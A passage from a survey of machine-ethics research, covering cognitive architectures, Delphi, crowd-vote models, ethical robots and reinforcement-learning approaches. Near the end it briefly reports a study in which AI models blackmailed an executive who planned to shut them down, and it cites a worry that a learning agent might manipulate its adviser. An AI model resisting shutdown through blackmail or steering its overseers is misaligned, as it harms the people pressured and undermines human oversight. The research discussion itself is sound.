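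*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which compares several architectures, reports that LIDA's motivational mechanisms are part of its conceptual model but have not yet been implemented. Their output therefore can't yet be compared with people's answers.

### Drives in CLARION

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun and his colleagues developed CLARION, an architecture with a separate subsystem for motives. *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture* (Wilson, Sun and Lynch, 2012) divides CLARION's built-in drives into low-level ones, such as hunger, and high-level ones, such as fairness, honour, nurturance, deference and belonging to a group. Some of the built-in motives are therefore moral or close to it.

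A decision in CLARION goes roughly as follows:

1. Each drive gets a strength. In the standard version this is gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline. The stimulus is how relevant the situation is to the drive, and the deficit is how far the need is unmet. The gain and baseline differ between individuals. The nurturance drive, for example, becomes strong when an agent that has had little chance to care for anyone meets an injured child.
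2. The active drives together select an explicit goal, such as helping the child. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) contrasts this with ACT-R, an older architecture that stores goals but doesn't connect them to underlying motives.
3. Two levels suggest actions that serve the goal. The implicit level is a neural network trained by experience, which gives each action a score and usually favours the highest. The explicit level applies rules.
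4. Another subsystem sets how likely each level is to decide. Drives affect this as well. A strong drive to avoid some threat, for instance, can make the agent rely more on its implicit level.

Motives can therefore change a verdict in CLARION even when the agent's rules stay the same. Suppose that in the footbridge case the explicit level always recommends pushing the man, because this saves more lives, while the implicit level recommends it only 10% of the time. If the implicit level makes 80% of the decisions, the agent pushes in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 28% of trials. If a calmer agent leaves only 30% of decisions to the implicit level, it pushes in 73% of trials. Researchers can compare these percentages with the percentage of participants who approve of the act. MoralDM gives only one answer per dilemma, so it is scored as equally correct whether 55% or 95% of participants agreed with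 it.

The extra detail makes it easier to fit the data for the wrong reasons. An agent whose implicit level makes 90% of the decisions and recommends pushing 20% of the time would also push in 28% of trials. Someone who knew only the 28% figure could not tell which description was correct.

Sun has published simulations of moral judgement using CLARION, which puts it ahead of LIDA in this respect. In a 2018 paper, Sun and Bretz compared a model based on motives with a rival theory in which emotion and reason compete. They reported that their model accounted for the data offered in support of the rival and for a wider range of findings. This evidence is weaker the more drives, gains and baselines they set after seeing the data. Predicting people's answers to new dilemmas with the same settings would be much stronger evidence than fitting their answers to old ones.

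*Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (Sun, 2024) treats psychologically realistic architectures as empirically validated and argues that human-like motives are central to aligning AI systems with human values and ethics. But success in simulating how people learn a skill, for example, is not evidence for CLARION's list of drives. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, CLARION's own documentation describes its coverage of motivation as rudimentary.

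### Honesty and a chocolate craving

*Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, 2013) describes an agent that chooses by anticipating how it will feel. Its design adds values and emotions to the belief-desire-intention model. In the paper's example, Max wants a chocolate and can either steal Mary's or ask her for it.

Each of Max's values has two numbers, both between −1 and 1. One is how important the value is to him, and the other is how far his society shares it. A value also has violation conditions, and for honesty these include stealing. When Max considers a plan, he anticipates four emotions: joy at goals achieved, distress at goals lost, pride in values restored, and self-reproach for values violated. The printed equations combine into:

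utility = (P / E) × (joy + pride − distress − self-reproach)

P is the plan's chance of success and E is the effort it requires. Joy and distress depend on how important the goals are. Pride and self-reproach depend on the two numbers for each value.

Suppose honesty has an importance of 0.6 and a social weight of 0.5, so stealing carries a self-reproach penalty of 1.1. Stealing has a 90% chance of success, asking has a 40% chance, and both take 1 unit of effort. If the chocolate is worth 1 to Max, stealing scores 0.9 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.09 and asking scores 0.4, so he asks. If his craving rises to 3, stealing scores 1.71 and asking scores 1.2, so he steals. Battaglino and colleagues intended a strong desire to be able to mislead the agent despite its sense of honesty. This isn't quite akrasia, though, because Max acts on a single overall score and has no separate judgement about what he ought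 to do.

The equations have some consequences that were probably unintended. They multiply both joy and self-reproach by the chance of success and divide both by the effort. If Max has two ways to steal and both score below zero, he will therefore prefer the one that is harder and less likely to work. The printed procedure also picks the plan with the highest score even when that score is negative. If stealing were the only plan on his list, Max would steal however much he valued honesty, although according to the paper he would give up the goal. Effort reduces the self-reproach that Max expects before the act but increases the self-reproach he feels afterwards.

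The agent also judges acts after they happen. It judges an act praiseworthy if the motive was to protect a threatened value, and blameworthy if the effects threaten a value, whatever the motive. The agent would not blame John, who tried to mislead Sally but told her the truth by mistake, unless its builder had listed the attempt itself as a violation of honesty.

Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented the model or compared it with human data. They planned to do both, and in particular to check whether the equations predict what people feel. The model needs two numbers for every value and one for every goal, as well as the chances and costs of each plan, so a good fit to a few stories about chocolate would be weak evidence for it.

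### Different mechanisms with the same answers

These designs could all produce the same refusal to push the man off the footbridge, but they describe different processes behind it. In MoralDM, a sacred value stops the person from comparing how many people would die. In CLARION, her drives may leave the decision to her implicit level. The value-sensitive agent would refuse because it expected too much self-reproach.

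*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) criticises the usual contrast between emotional and rational processes and replaces it with two methods of learning. One attaches value directly to types of action from past experience. The other uses a model of causes and effects to predict an action's results. On this account, pushing someone seems wrong even when the predicted results favour it, because pushing people has usually turned out badly, whereas few people have had any such experience with flipping a railway switch.

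Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2008) argue in *The psychology of moral reasoning* that emotions and moral evaluations come from independent mechanisms that run in parallel. The woman on the footbridge may feel horror and also judge the push to be wrong, without the horror causing the judgement. If they are right, an agent whose emotions determine its moral choices is an incorrect model of how people make theirs, even if all its choices match people's.

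Researchers need more than verdicts to decide between these accounts. Blass and Forbus cite evidence that people make moral judgements quickly, even while busy with another mental task, and often think of a justification only afterwards. They take this to favour analogy over reasoning from rules. But values people have learned to attach to actions would also produce quick judgements, so researchers can't use speed to distinguish this theory from Cushman's. They might learn more by having participants read several solved dilemmas before judging a new one. If people reason by analogy, changing the solved cases should change their verdicts. If they rely on values learned over years of experience, their verdicts should hardly change.

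### Whether people's answers are the right ones

Even a correct explanation of why people make a moral judgement wouldn't show that the judgement was right. In the convoy dilemma, the answer counted as correct for MoralDM is to let 1,000 people die rather than cause 100 deaths. Ritov and Baron called this preference for inaction "omission bias" in the title of their paper, and a utilitarian would say that the program had reproduced a mistake.

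The modellers can reply that they aim to explain moral judgement, so their models should reproduce people's biases, just as a good model of vision should reproduce the errors people make with optical illusions. Reproducing a bias does not imply that it is correct. Battaglino and colleagues want believable characters for stories and games, and they say explicitly that they are not modelling ideal moral deliberation. A character who gives in and steals the chocolate may be more believable than one who never does.

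This reply works as long as the model is used only to explain or imitate people. Blass and Forbus, however, argue that machines must learn and reason about morality as people do if people are to trust them with decisions, for example when driving a car on a motorway. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether the answers are right. In the supplement to their paper, they make an exception for criminals and psychopaths, who should not be able to program machines to pursue their own ends at other people's expense. The exception is sensible, but it depends on a moral standard that doesn't come from the data, since a criminal's answers are also evidence of how people judge.

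## Systems trained on large numbers of people's verdicts

Modellers of moral psychology use people's answers to test a theory of how people think. Other researchers train a bottom-up system on cases that people have labelled, without using such a theory or giving the system a definition of "wrong". The Andersons' programs learned in a similar way, but from only a handful of cases that ethicists had judged.

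### A network for killing and letting die

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini published an early system of this kind, which he built to test a suggestion by the particularist Jonathan Dancy. Critics had asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without general principles, and he answered that artificial neural networks might show how. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and training adjusts the strength of the connections.

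Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a later version of the network. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive, a consequence or both. For example, killing to make money is impermissible, but killing in self-defence and thereby saving many innocent people is permissible. Guarini assigned the labels, so the network learned one person's verdicts rather than those of many people.

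The network takes in a case one phrase at a time, each coded as a list of numbers. After each phrase, 24 hidden units compute new values from that phrase and from a copy of their previous values, which serves as a working memory. A single output unit then gives 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. In a companion article, Guarini reports using 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Training went much better when he also gave the network verdicts on unfinished cases, such as "Jill kills Jack" without the motive.

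Guarini then examined the hidden units. In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The case represents aborting a difficult pregnancy that resulted from rape. The network classified the killing as impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to. But the hidden units' values for this case were closer to those for the permissible cases, because many permissible cases shared its other features. Those features counted in favour of the act, and the killing outweighed them. Guarini concluded that the network is best described by "contributory" principles, each of which counts for or against an act without settling the verdict. This is evidence against Dancy's suggestion, because the network seems to have learned principles of a sort.

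The 2006 work included a second network, which looks for similar cases that the first has judged differently. People also argue about ethics by comparing such cases. The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined someone who wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if she disconnects herself. Many people think she may do so, and Thomson argued that anyone who agrees should also permit abortion after rape. A program can find such a pair, but a person still has to decide whether the difference between killing and letting die justifies the two verdicts, and if not, which one to change. Guarini accepts that his classifier can't offer reasons to itself or to anyone else.

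### A vote among a million models

When many people supply the labels, they disagree, and the builder has to combine their verdicts. The Andersons wanted to keep machines away from questions that divide ethicists. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed settling such questions by a vote.

Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Visitors see 13 pairs of outcomes per session and pick the less bad outcome in each. Each outcome is encoded as numbers that represent whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types, including pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The team used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people.

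For each voter, the program estimates a list of weights β, one for each feature. An outcome with features x gets the score β·x, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The model gives the probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z as

Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's recorded choices most probable. It then averages the weights of all the voters, and the car chooses the outcome that scores highest on the average. The team meant this only for emergencies in which the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

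Suppose there are three voters and only two features. The car can hit a wall and kill three adults, or swerve and kill one child.

| Voter | Weight per adult killed | Weight per child killed | Score for the wall | Score for swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | swerve |
| Ben | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | swerve |
| Chloe | −1 | −9 | −3 | −9 | wall |
| Average | −1 | −4 | −3 | −4 | wall |

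Two of the three voters would swerve, but the car hits the wall because Chloe's weight for children is large enough to outweigh the other two. In this model, a large weight means that a voter chooses very consistently, so more consistent voters have more influence.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. When Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a vote among the separate voter models, the two picked the same winner in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. But both are estimates, so their agreement doesn't show how well either predicts what people would choose. The average voter made only about 14 choices, which is few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features, the method found the right winner 84% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92% with 100. The team also proved that almost any common voting rule would accept the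 averaged model's winner, but the proof starts from the averaged model, so it doesn't justify averaging.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging affects minorities. They imagined two groups, each with one shared set of weights, and gave every voter's weights the same overall size so that nobody could dominate as Chloe does. The minority still won less than its share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grew as the groups disagreed more often. By their formulas, a group with 30% of the voters wins about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all cases, but only about 13% if they disagree on five-sixths.

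Voters could also lie about their weights. The majority can always exaggerate its weights enough to make the average match its true view. If the two sides reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Choosing one voter at random and following her weights would give the minority a proportionate share of influence and remove any reason to lie, but few people would want one randomly chosen person to decide whom cars should hit.

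Noothigattu and colleagues concede that their list of features is contentious. It includes gender and profession, which many people think should not affect who lives, and omits the degree and probability of harm. Voters could give a feature a weight of zero, but they could not add one that was missing from the website.

### Delphi's training and scores

A system that accepts ordinary sentences doesn't need a fixed list of features. The best-known one is Delphi, which a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in October 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented it as a first step towards teaching machines everyday moral sense. Delphi rates helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child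 as wrong.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article by the same group, describes the training in detail. The group took a language model of 11 billion parameters, already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. The number of separate human verdicts is smaller, because the group generated many items automatically. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the claim that it is rude to do so, with "no, it is kind" as the right answer.

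Delphi answers questions in several formats, without giving reasons. In the yes/no format, it agrees or disagrees with a claim such as "women cannot be scientists". In the free-form format, it classifies a situation as good, bad or up to the individual, and adds a short phrase such as "it is irresponsible".

Delphi scored 92.8% on sentences from the Norm Bank that it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. To produce these scores, three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible. This test is easier to pass than one in which people judge the situation before seeing the program's answer, since several answers may be plausible.

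Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models need explicit moral teaching, but their other results make the case look weaker. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples, and Delphi's own model reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the Norm Bank. Much of GPT-3's deficit without examples may therefore have arisen because the prompt didn't show what kind of answer the crowdworkers expected. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples, and the comparison includes no later model.

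The team also tested Delphi on ETHICS, a dataset published by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021, which has separate sets of labelled examples for justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. After training on 100 examples from each set, Delphi outperformed the models it was built from by 2.5% to 100.9% in relative terms, where a rise from 20% to 40% correct would count as 100%. Part of the common-sense set was already in the Norm Bank, but the team reports that the rest was new to Delphi. Training on everyday verdicts evidently helps a model predict labels in the other sets, but this doesn't show that Delphi reasons as a deontologist on one set and as a utilitarian on the next.

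General language models have since made separate programs like Delphi largely unnecessary for answering such questions. A current chatbot will judge the bear cases and explain its verdicts, so researchers now test the explanations too. These chatbots also learn from many people's verdicts, but in another form, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers.

### What the public found

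Visitors sent Delphi over four million queries, and within days they were sharing its worst answers. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that users could fairly easily get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts from it. Delphi also rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". The institute added a disclaimer, and later required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything.

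These examples don't show how often Delphi went wrong, because people share the answers that are funny or shocking. But they include kinds of questions that the 92.8% test score didn't cover. The test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences, and crowdworkers describing everyday life seldom mention genocide. The public, by contrast, asked about whatever seemed likely to make the system fail.

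Jiang and colleagues then tested whether Delphi would deny human rights to particular groups. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often those about poor, homeless and lower-class people. When the team changed the wording to "should have the right", Delphi rejected 0.2%. The team also collected corrected answers to about 78,000 queries from the public trial and trained a new version on them, which cut the two error rates to 0.7% and 0.1%.

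### From opinion to obligation

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), published within weeks of Delphi's release, Zeerak Talat and colleagues argue, among other objections, that Delphi turns descriptions into norms. The crowdworkers' labels are evidence of what some people think, but Delphi outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong". Philosophers usually trace this problem to David Hume. Statements about what people do or believe don't by themselves imply what anyone ought to do.

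The critics also asked whose opinions the program had learned. Delphi says it is normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people consider it offensive, but a crowdworker in Ohio may not know that. Talat and colleagues also argued that people work out moral questions by disputing them, and that automated verdicts discourage this. Unlike a label, a nurse who thinks a sedative is wrong can explain why to the patient's family, and may change her mind if they argue with her. The critics also faulted the Delphi team for dismissing moral theory as "arbitrary and simplistic" for real situations, and called for teams that include people trained in ethics.

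In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts moral judgements and doesn't prescribe a moral truth. They release the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents, acknowledge that it represents a narrow group, and state that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend starting from people's verdicts by arguing that a researcher who writes down principles has to rely heavily on her own values, whereas collecting many other people's judgements reduces her influence. They cite John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in the judgements of many people. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule widely held beliefs, which the team also accepts.

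The reply is fair as long as people use Delphi only to study opinion. But the article also presents, as successes, using Delphi to steer characters in a text-based game away from harmful acts and to select the more moral sentences for a story. In those uses, its predictions work as norms. The human rights test raises a similar difficulty. The team counted every rejected right as an error, whatever the crowdworkers believed, so it relied on a moral standard that didn't come from the crowd.

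The hybrid system they built next has the same feature. It combines Delphi's verdicts on a sentence, its parts and its paraphrases with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and picks the verdict that best fits them all. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on provocative queries from the public and 2% worse on the Norm Bank. The lower Norm Bank score is a defect if agreement with the crowd is the right standard, but someone who thinks that the rules are sometimes right and the crowd wrong could regard part of the drop as an improvement. The system also shows which rules and verdicts conflict, so a critic can dispute them.

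*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, a 2021 article on using the public's values in healthcare, suggests asking what people would say if they were not misinformed, confused or biased, as they sometimes are. The aim is to narrow the gap between what people think is right and what is right. The method would correct a verdict that rests on a false belief about a drug. It works less well for bias, because deciding which opinions are biased often requires a moral view. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson avoid this problem by using surveys only to settle facts.

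### Reasons and wording

Even if everyone agreed that the crowd was right, a high score would not show that a program had grasped why an act is wrong. Suppose one program judges the bear cases by working out that saving a child's life is important enough to justify killing a bear and that pleasing a child is not. Another has learned only that "save" tends to occur in sentences that people approve of. Both would give the crowd's answers to these cases, and they would also agree on most of the Norm Bank, because people usually write "save" when somebody has a good reason for acting.

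The two programs give different verdicts on sentences that pair a terrible act with approving words. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of query that Delphi gets wrong and people rarely do. This suggests that Delphi sometimes works like the second program. Its performance on 259 sentences that the team wrote to vary the context is evidence against this. When an added detail changed people's verdicts, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, though it matched the size of the change in only 74.5% of cases. But a program could get the direction right by learning which added words people approve of.

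Single examples are hard to interpret for the same reason. CleanTechnica's *Put This AI Ethics Bot To The Test* (2021) describes 10 or 15 more attempts to get Delphi to accept running someone over, and takes its eventual change of verdict as a sign of nuance. Delphi may have responded to a new reason or only to different wording. Its different answers about "have the right" and "should have the right" could also be a quirk of wording, though the team suggests that Delphi had learned a real distinction between how the world is and how people want it to be.

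Researchers can separate the two explanations better by changing one thing at a time. The verdict should stay the same when they reword a case but keep every morally relevant fact, and it should change when they alter a fact that matters enough but keep nearly all the words. Guarini's network passes the rewording test trivially, because each phrase has only one code and nobody can reword it. Delphi accepts any sentence, so it needs both tests, and somebody must first decide which facts are relevant.

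## Experiments with robots and simulated worlds

Researchers have tested some ethical programs by letting them act, usually on small robots or in simulation. They do this because a moving robot has to work out for itself what each of its actions would lead to and choose one in time, whereas Delphi judges acts that somebody has already described in a sentence.

### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built the consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues later verified by model checking. It simulates each action open to the robot and scores the danger to the robot and to any person nearby from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In the paper's illustration, a person is walking towards a hole:

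| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | person falls in |

The engine puts the person's safety first, so the robot goes right and bumps into her.

The trials used e-pucks, wheeled robots small enough to hold in one hand. Robot A had the engine, and robot H, which did not, stood in for the human. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, in an arena of about two metres by two. A tracking system gave A the hole's position, but H could not detect it. Twice a second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves for A, projecting each one ten seconds ahead.

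Because there were so many moves, Winfield and colleagues scored them by a formula instead of the 0–10 table. One part of the formula pulled A towards its goal. A second, stronger part pulled A towards H whenever the simulation showed H in danger. They say the second part was not strictly necessary but made A react much faster. The trials therefore don't show that A could have rescued H in time by comparing outcomes without this pull.

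In the first set of trials, A was alone and always avoided the hole. In the second, H headed straight for the hole, and A intercepted H in every run. H's own collision avoidance then turned H away from the hole. The third set added another "human", H2, at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one "human" in about 58%, including 9% in which it saved both, and neither in the other 42%. Only about a third of the "humans" in these runs escaped.

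Robot A often failed because its engine started afresh every half second. When robots H and H2 were in equal danger, A turned towards one, then the other, and reached neither. Most of its successes came from chance differences in starting position or timing, which made one robot seem to be in danger first.

Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should come from ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable if the question is whom to save, but A's failure didn't depend on that question. Almost anyone would agree that saving either robot is better than saving neither. A had nothing like an intention in Michael Bratman's sense, which would have made it continue a rescue once it had started. Tossing a coin and sticking to the result would probably have saved more robots.

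### Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used two NAO robots, the small humanoid model on which the Andersons had installed their medication reminder. One played the human. The other had an "ethical layer" based on Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them unless this would harm a human, and protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two laws. The arena contained two tables, A and B, and the experimenters designated one of them as dangerous.

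About once a second, the robot guessed which table the "human" was heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then simulated going to each table or to one of three points on the "human's" path. The four experiments used the same code:

1. The robot's goal was the dangerous table, and nobody gave it an order. It went to the safe table instead.
2. The "human" ordered it aloud to go to the dangerous table, and it obeyed.
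3. The "human" walked towards the dangerous table. The robot blocked its path, although this took the robot closer to the danger.
4. The "human" did the same after ordering the robot to the other table. The robot blocked its path first and then carried out the order.

The robot behaved as the laws require in all the trials shown, five for each experiment. The setup made this easier, because the robot's top speed was 8 cm per second and the "human's" was 3. The "human" also stopped whenever the robot came within half a metre, whereas a person might walk round it.

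However, the printed formula doesn't always prioritize the human's safety. For each option, the robot predicts her safety on a scale from 0 to 1, which rises with her distance from the danger. If the figure is 0.75 or less, it becomes the option's score. If it is higher, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot obeys its orders. Suppose nobody has given an order and the human will end up 30 cm from the danger if the robot does nothing. Doing nothing scores 0.62. Blocking her path would keep her safe but leave the robot 20 cm from the danger, which scores 0.38 at most. The robot would therefore let her continue toward the danger, contrary to the first law. None of the four experiments included such a case.

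Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, describe a robot that watches a person choose between response buttons. If she heads for the wrong one, the robot waves its arms to point out the right one. By changing how the robot valued the outcomes it predicted, they made the same robot compete with her or work against her. They conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build.

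### The ethical governor and its guilt variable

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a component that checks a military robot's decisions to fire. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapons, and works in four steps:

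1. It turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks these against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches for the weapon and firing position that would stop the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best choice would do too much harm for the military value of the target, it blocks the attack.

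In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral and its controller proposes an attack. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the attack and reports the reason to the commander. In another, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a firing position that spares both buildings and permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

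These simulations are close to walk-throughs, since the team wrote the scenarios and the statements about the target were correct. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that robots could not yet reliably tell soldiers from civilians in most situations, and they assume this will change. If the drone mistook mourners for soldiers in an open field, the governor would permit the attack even if every later step worked perfectly.

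A second component, the ethical adaptor, contains a number that the team calls guilt. After each attack, the robot compares the actual harm to civilians and their property with its forecast. If the harm was significantly worse, guilt rises. Criticism from human operators can also raise it. In the team's example, a drone bombs a target, expecting no civilian harm. Two civilians die and a building is badly damaged. Each civilian death counts 1, the underestimate of casualties counts 50 and the underestimate of damage counts 25. The team multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

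0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This exceeds the limit for the drone's most destructive weapons, so the adaptor switches off its bombs. The drone attacks a second target with missiles and again kills more civilians than it forecast. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100 and the adaptor disables all the weapons. Guilt can't fall during a mission, although an operator can override the adaptor.

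The team chose the weights arbitrarily, as a demonstration, but the design still makes the guilt variable measure bad forecasting more than harm done. A drone that correctly forecast twenty civilian deaths would add no guilt from its own assessment, while one that forecast none and killed two would lose its bombs. Bad forecasting is a sensible reason to take weapons away from a machine, but people usually also feel guilty about harm they foresaw. Arkin and colleagues state that the robot feels nothing and that "guilt" refers only to the variable.

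Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback from the US Defense Department about whether it would use the architecture. In an interview with Robohub, he said his group had since developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

### Ethics as reward

Engineers wrote the rules in all these robots by hand. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and learns which choices bring the highest total. A builder can try to make such an agent ethical by designing the reward to favor ethical actions.

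David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman argued for using reinforcement learning to model ethical decisions in *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016). One of their examples is Stuart Armstrong's "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is right to bake cakes for people or to kill them, and considers each equally likely. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask somebody which is right and then act. The agent receives a reward of 1 for baking the cake if baking is right, 3 for killing the three people if killing is right, and nothing if it does the wrong one.

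Baking at once has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and killing at once has 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. An agent that asks first will always choose correctly, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The best policy is therefore to ask. The agent asks in order to get more reward, so nobody had to program a rule about consulting people.

This result can fail when the agent values later rewards slightly less than immediate ones, as reinforcement learners usually do, because asking delays the reward. Suppose each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 5% and the agent is 90% sure that killing is right. Killing at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while asking first is worth 0.95 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.66, so the agent kills three people without asking. It does this because it receives no penalty for a wrongful killing. A large penalty would make it ask, but then the builder must already know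 that killing the wrong people is much worse than failing to bake a cake. Armstrong also worried that an agent might try to influence the answer, for instance by steering its adviser towards the more rewarding option. Abel and colleagues avoid this by treating the right answer as a fixed fact that the agent can discover but not change.

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin try to spare builders from listing every ethical consideration. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing. Their program first learns from records of human behaviour how people usually act in each situation. It then adjusts the agent's ordinary reward, adding a penalty for doing something people almost never do and a bonus for doing something they nearly always do. In simple simulations of fetching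 milk and driving a car, this reduced unethical behaviour without a separate rule for each kind of case. But because the method treats usual behaviour as right, an agent that learned from a road where most drivers speed could receive a penalty for keeping to the limit.

### Text games

Text games offer a wider range of temptations than a grid or a small arena. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues annotated 25 text adventures for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), marking which actions harm or help the player or others, and how much. The games often reward theft or violence. The team gave a game-playing agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on labelled examples of everyday morality. Whenever this model classed an action as immoral, the program lowered the agent's estimate of that action's value. The agent then behaved less immorally and scored about as well as before. However,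 the agents of the time earned only a few percent of the available points, and an agent that gets stuck early has few opportunities to gain by acting immorally.

A follow-up by Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and colleagues, *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with earlier methods, while slightly improving the score. MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), is much larger, with 134 choose-your-own-adventure games and over half a million scenes. A language model labelled harms in these scenes, such as deception and the pursuit of power. The team found some conflict between earning points and behaving well. Language-model agents did less harm when instructed to act morally, but they usually earned fewer points.

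More recent work uses language models that can do far more than these agents. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues trained a small language model on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. One reward penalised the model for betraying a partner who had just cooperated, and another increased with the players' combined score. Some of what the model learned carried over to similar games. Other researchers have used simulated workplaces instead of adventure games. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several developers managed a fictional company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. Many tried to blackmail him, although they earned no points for doing so.

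### Keeping moral reasoning separate

When a single reward function combines an agent's goals and moral limits, no separate part of the agent represents its view of right and wrong. People can't see why the agent made a choice, and they can't correct its ethics without retraining the whole agent. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) call this the flattening problem in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*.

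GRACE divides the agent into three parts. A moral module uses written reasons to determine which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which could be a language model, chooses whichever permissible action best serves its goal. A guard then blocks any action that doesn't fit a permissible type. A human adviser can correct the moral module by saying what the agent should have done and why.

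In the paper's running example, an AI therapist has a reason to protect private information. A patient writes that she is going to the park to hurt herself. Her location is private, so the moral module requires the therapist to protect it, and the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the risk. The moral module adds this as a new reason that takes priority over privacy. If the therapist then tries to call for help, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

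The next patient says the same but also asks the therapist not to intervene. The therapist has a reason to follow patients' wishes and a reason to report the risk, but no ranking between them. The moral module therefore permits both options and leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which may consider both how great the danger is and how each option would affect its own goal. The decision-making module thus makes the hardest moral choice in the example, although GRACE was meant to keep it out of moral reasoning. The adviser could rank the two reasons afterwards, but that may be too late to save the patient.

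Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept versions, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are building a full system. They have not yet measured how reliably it follows its norms, how much performance it loses, or whether real overseers can correct it.

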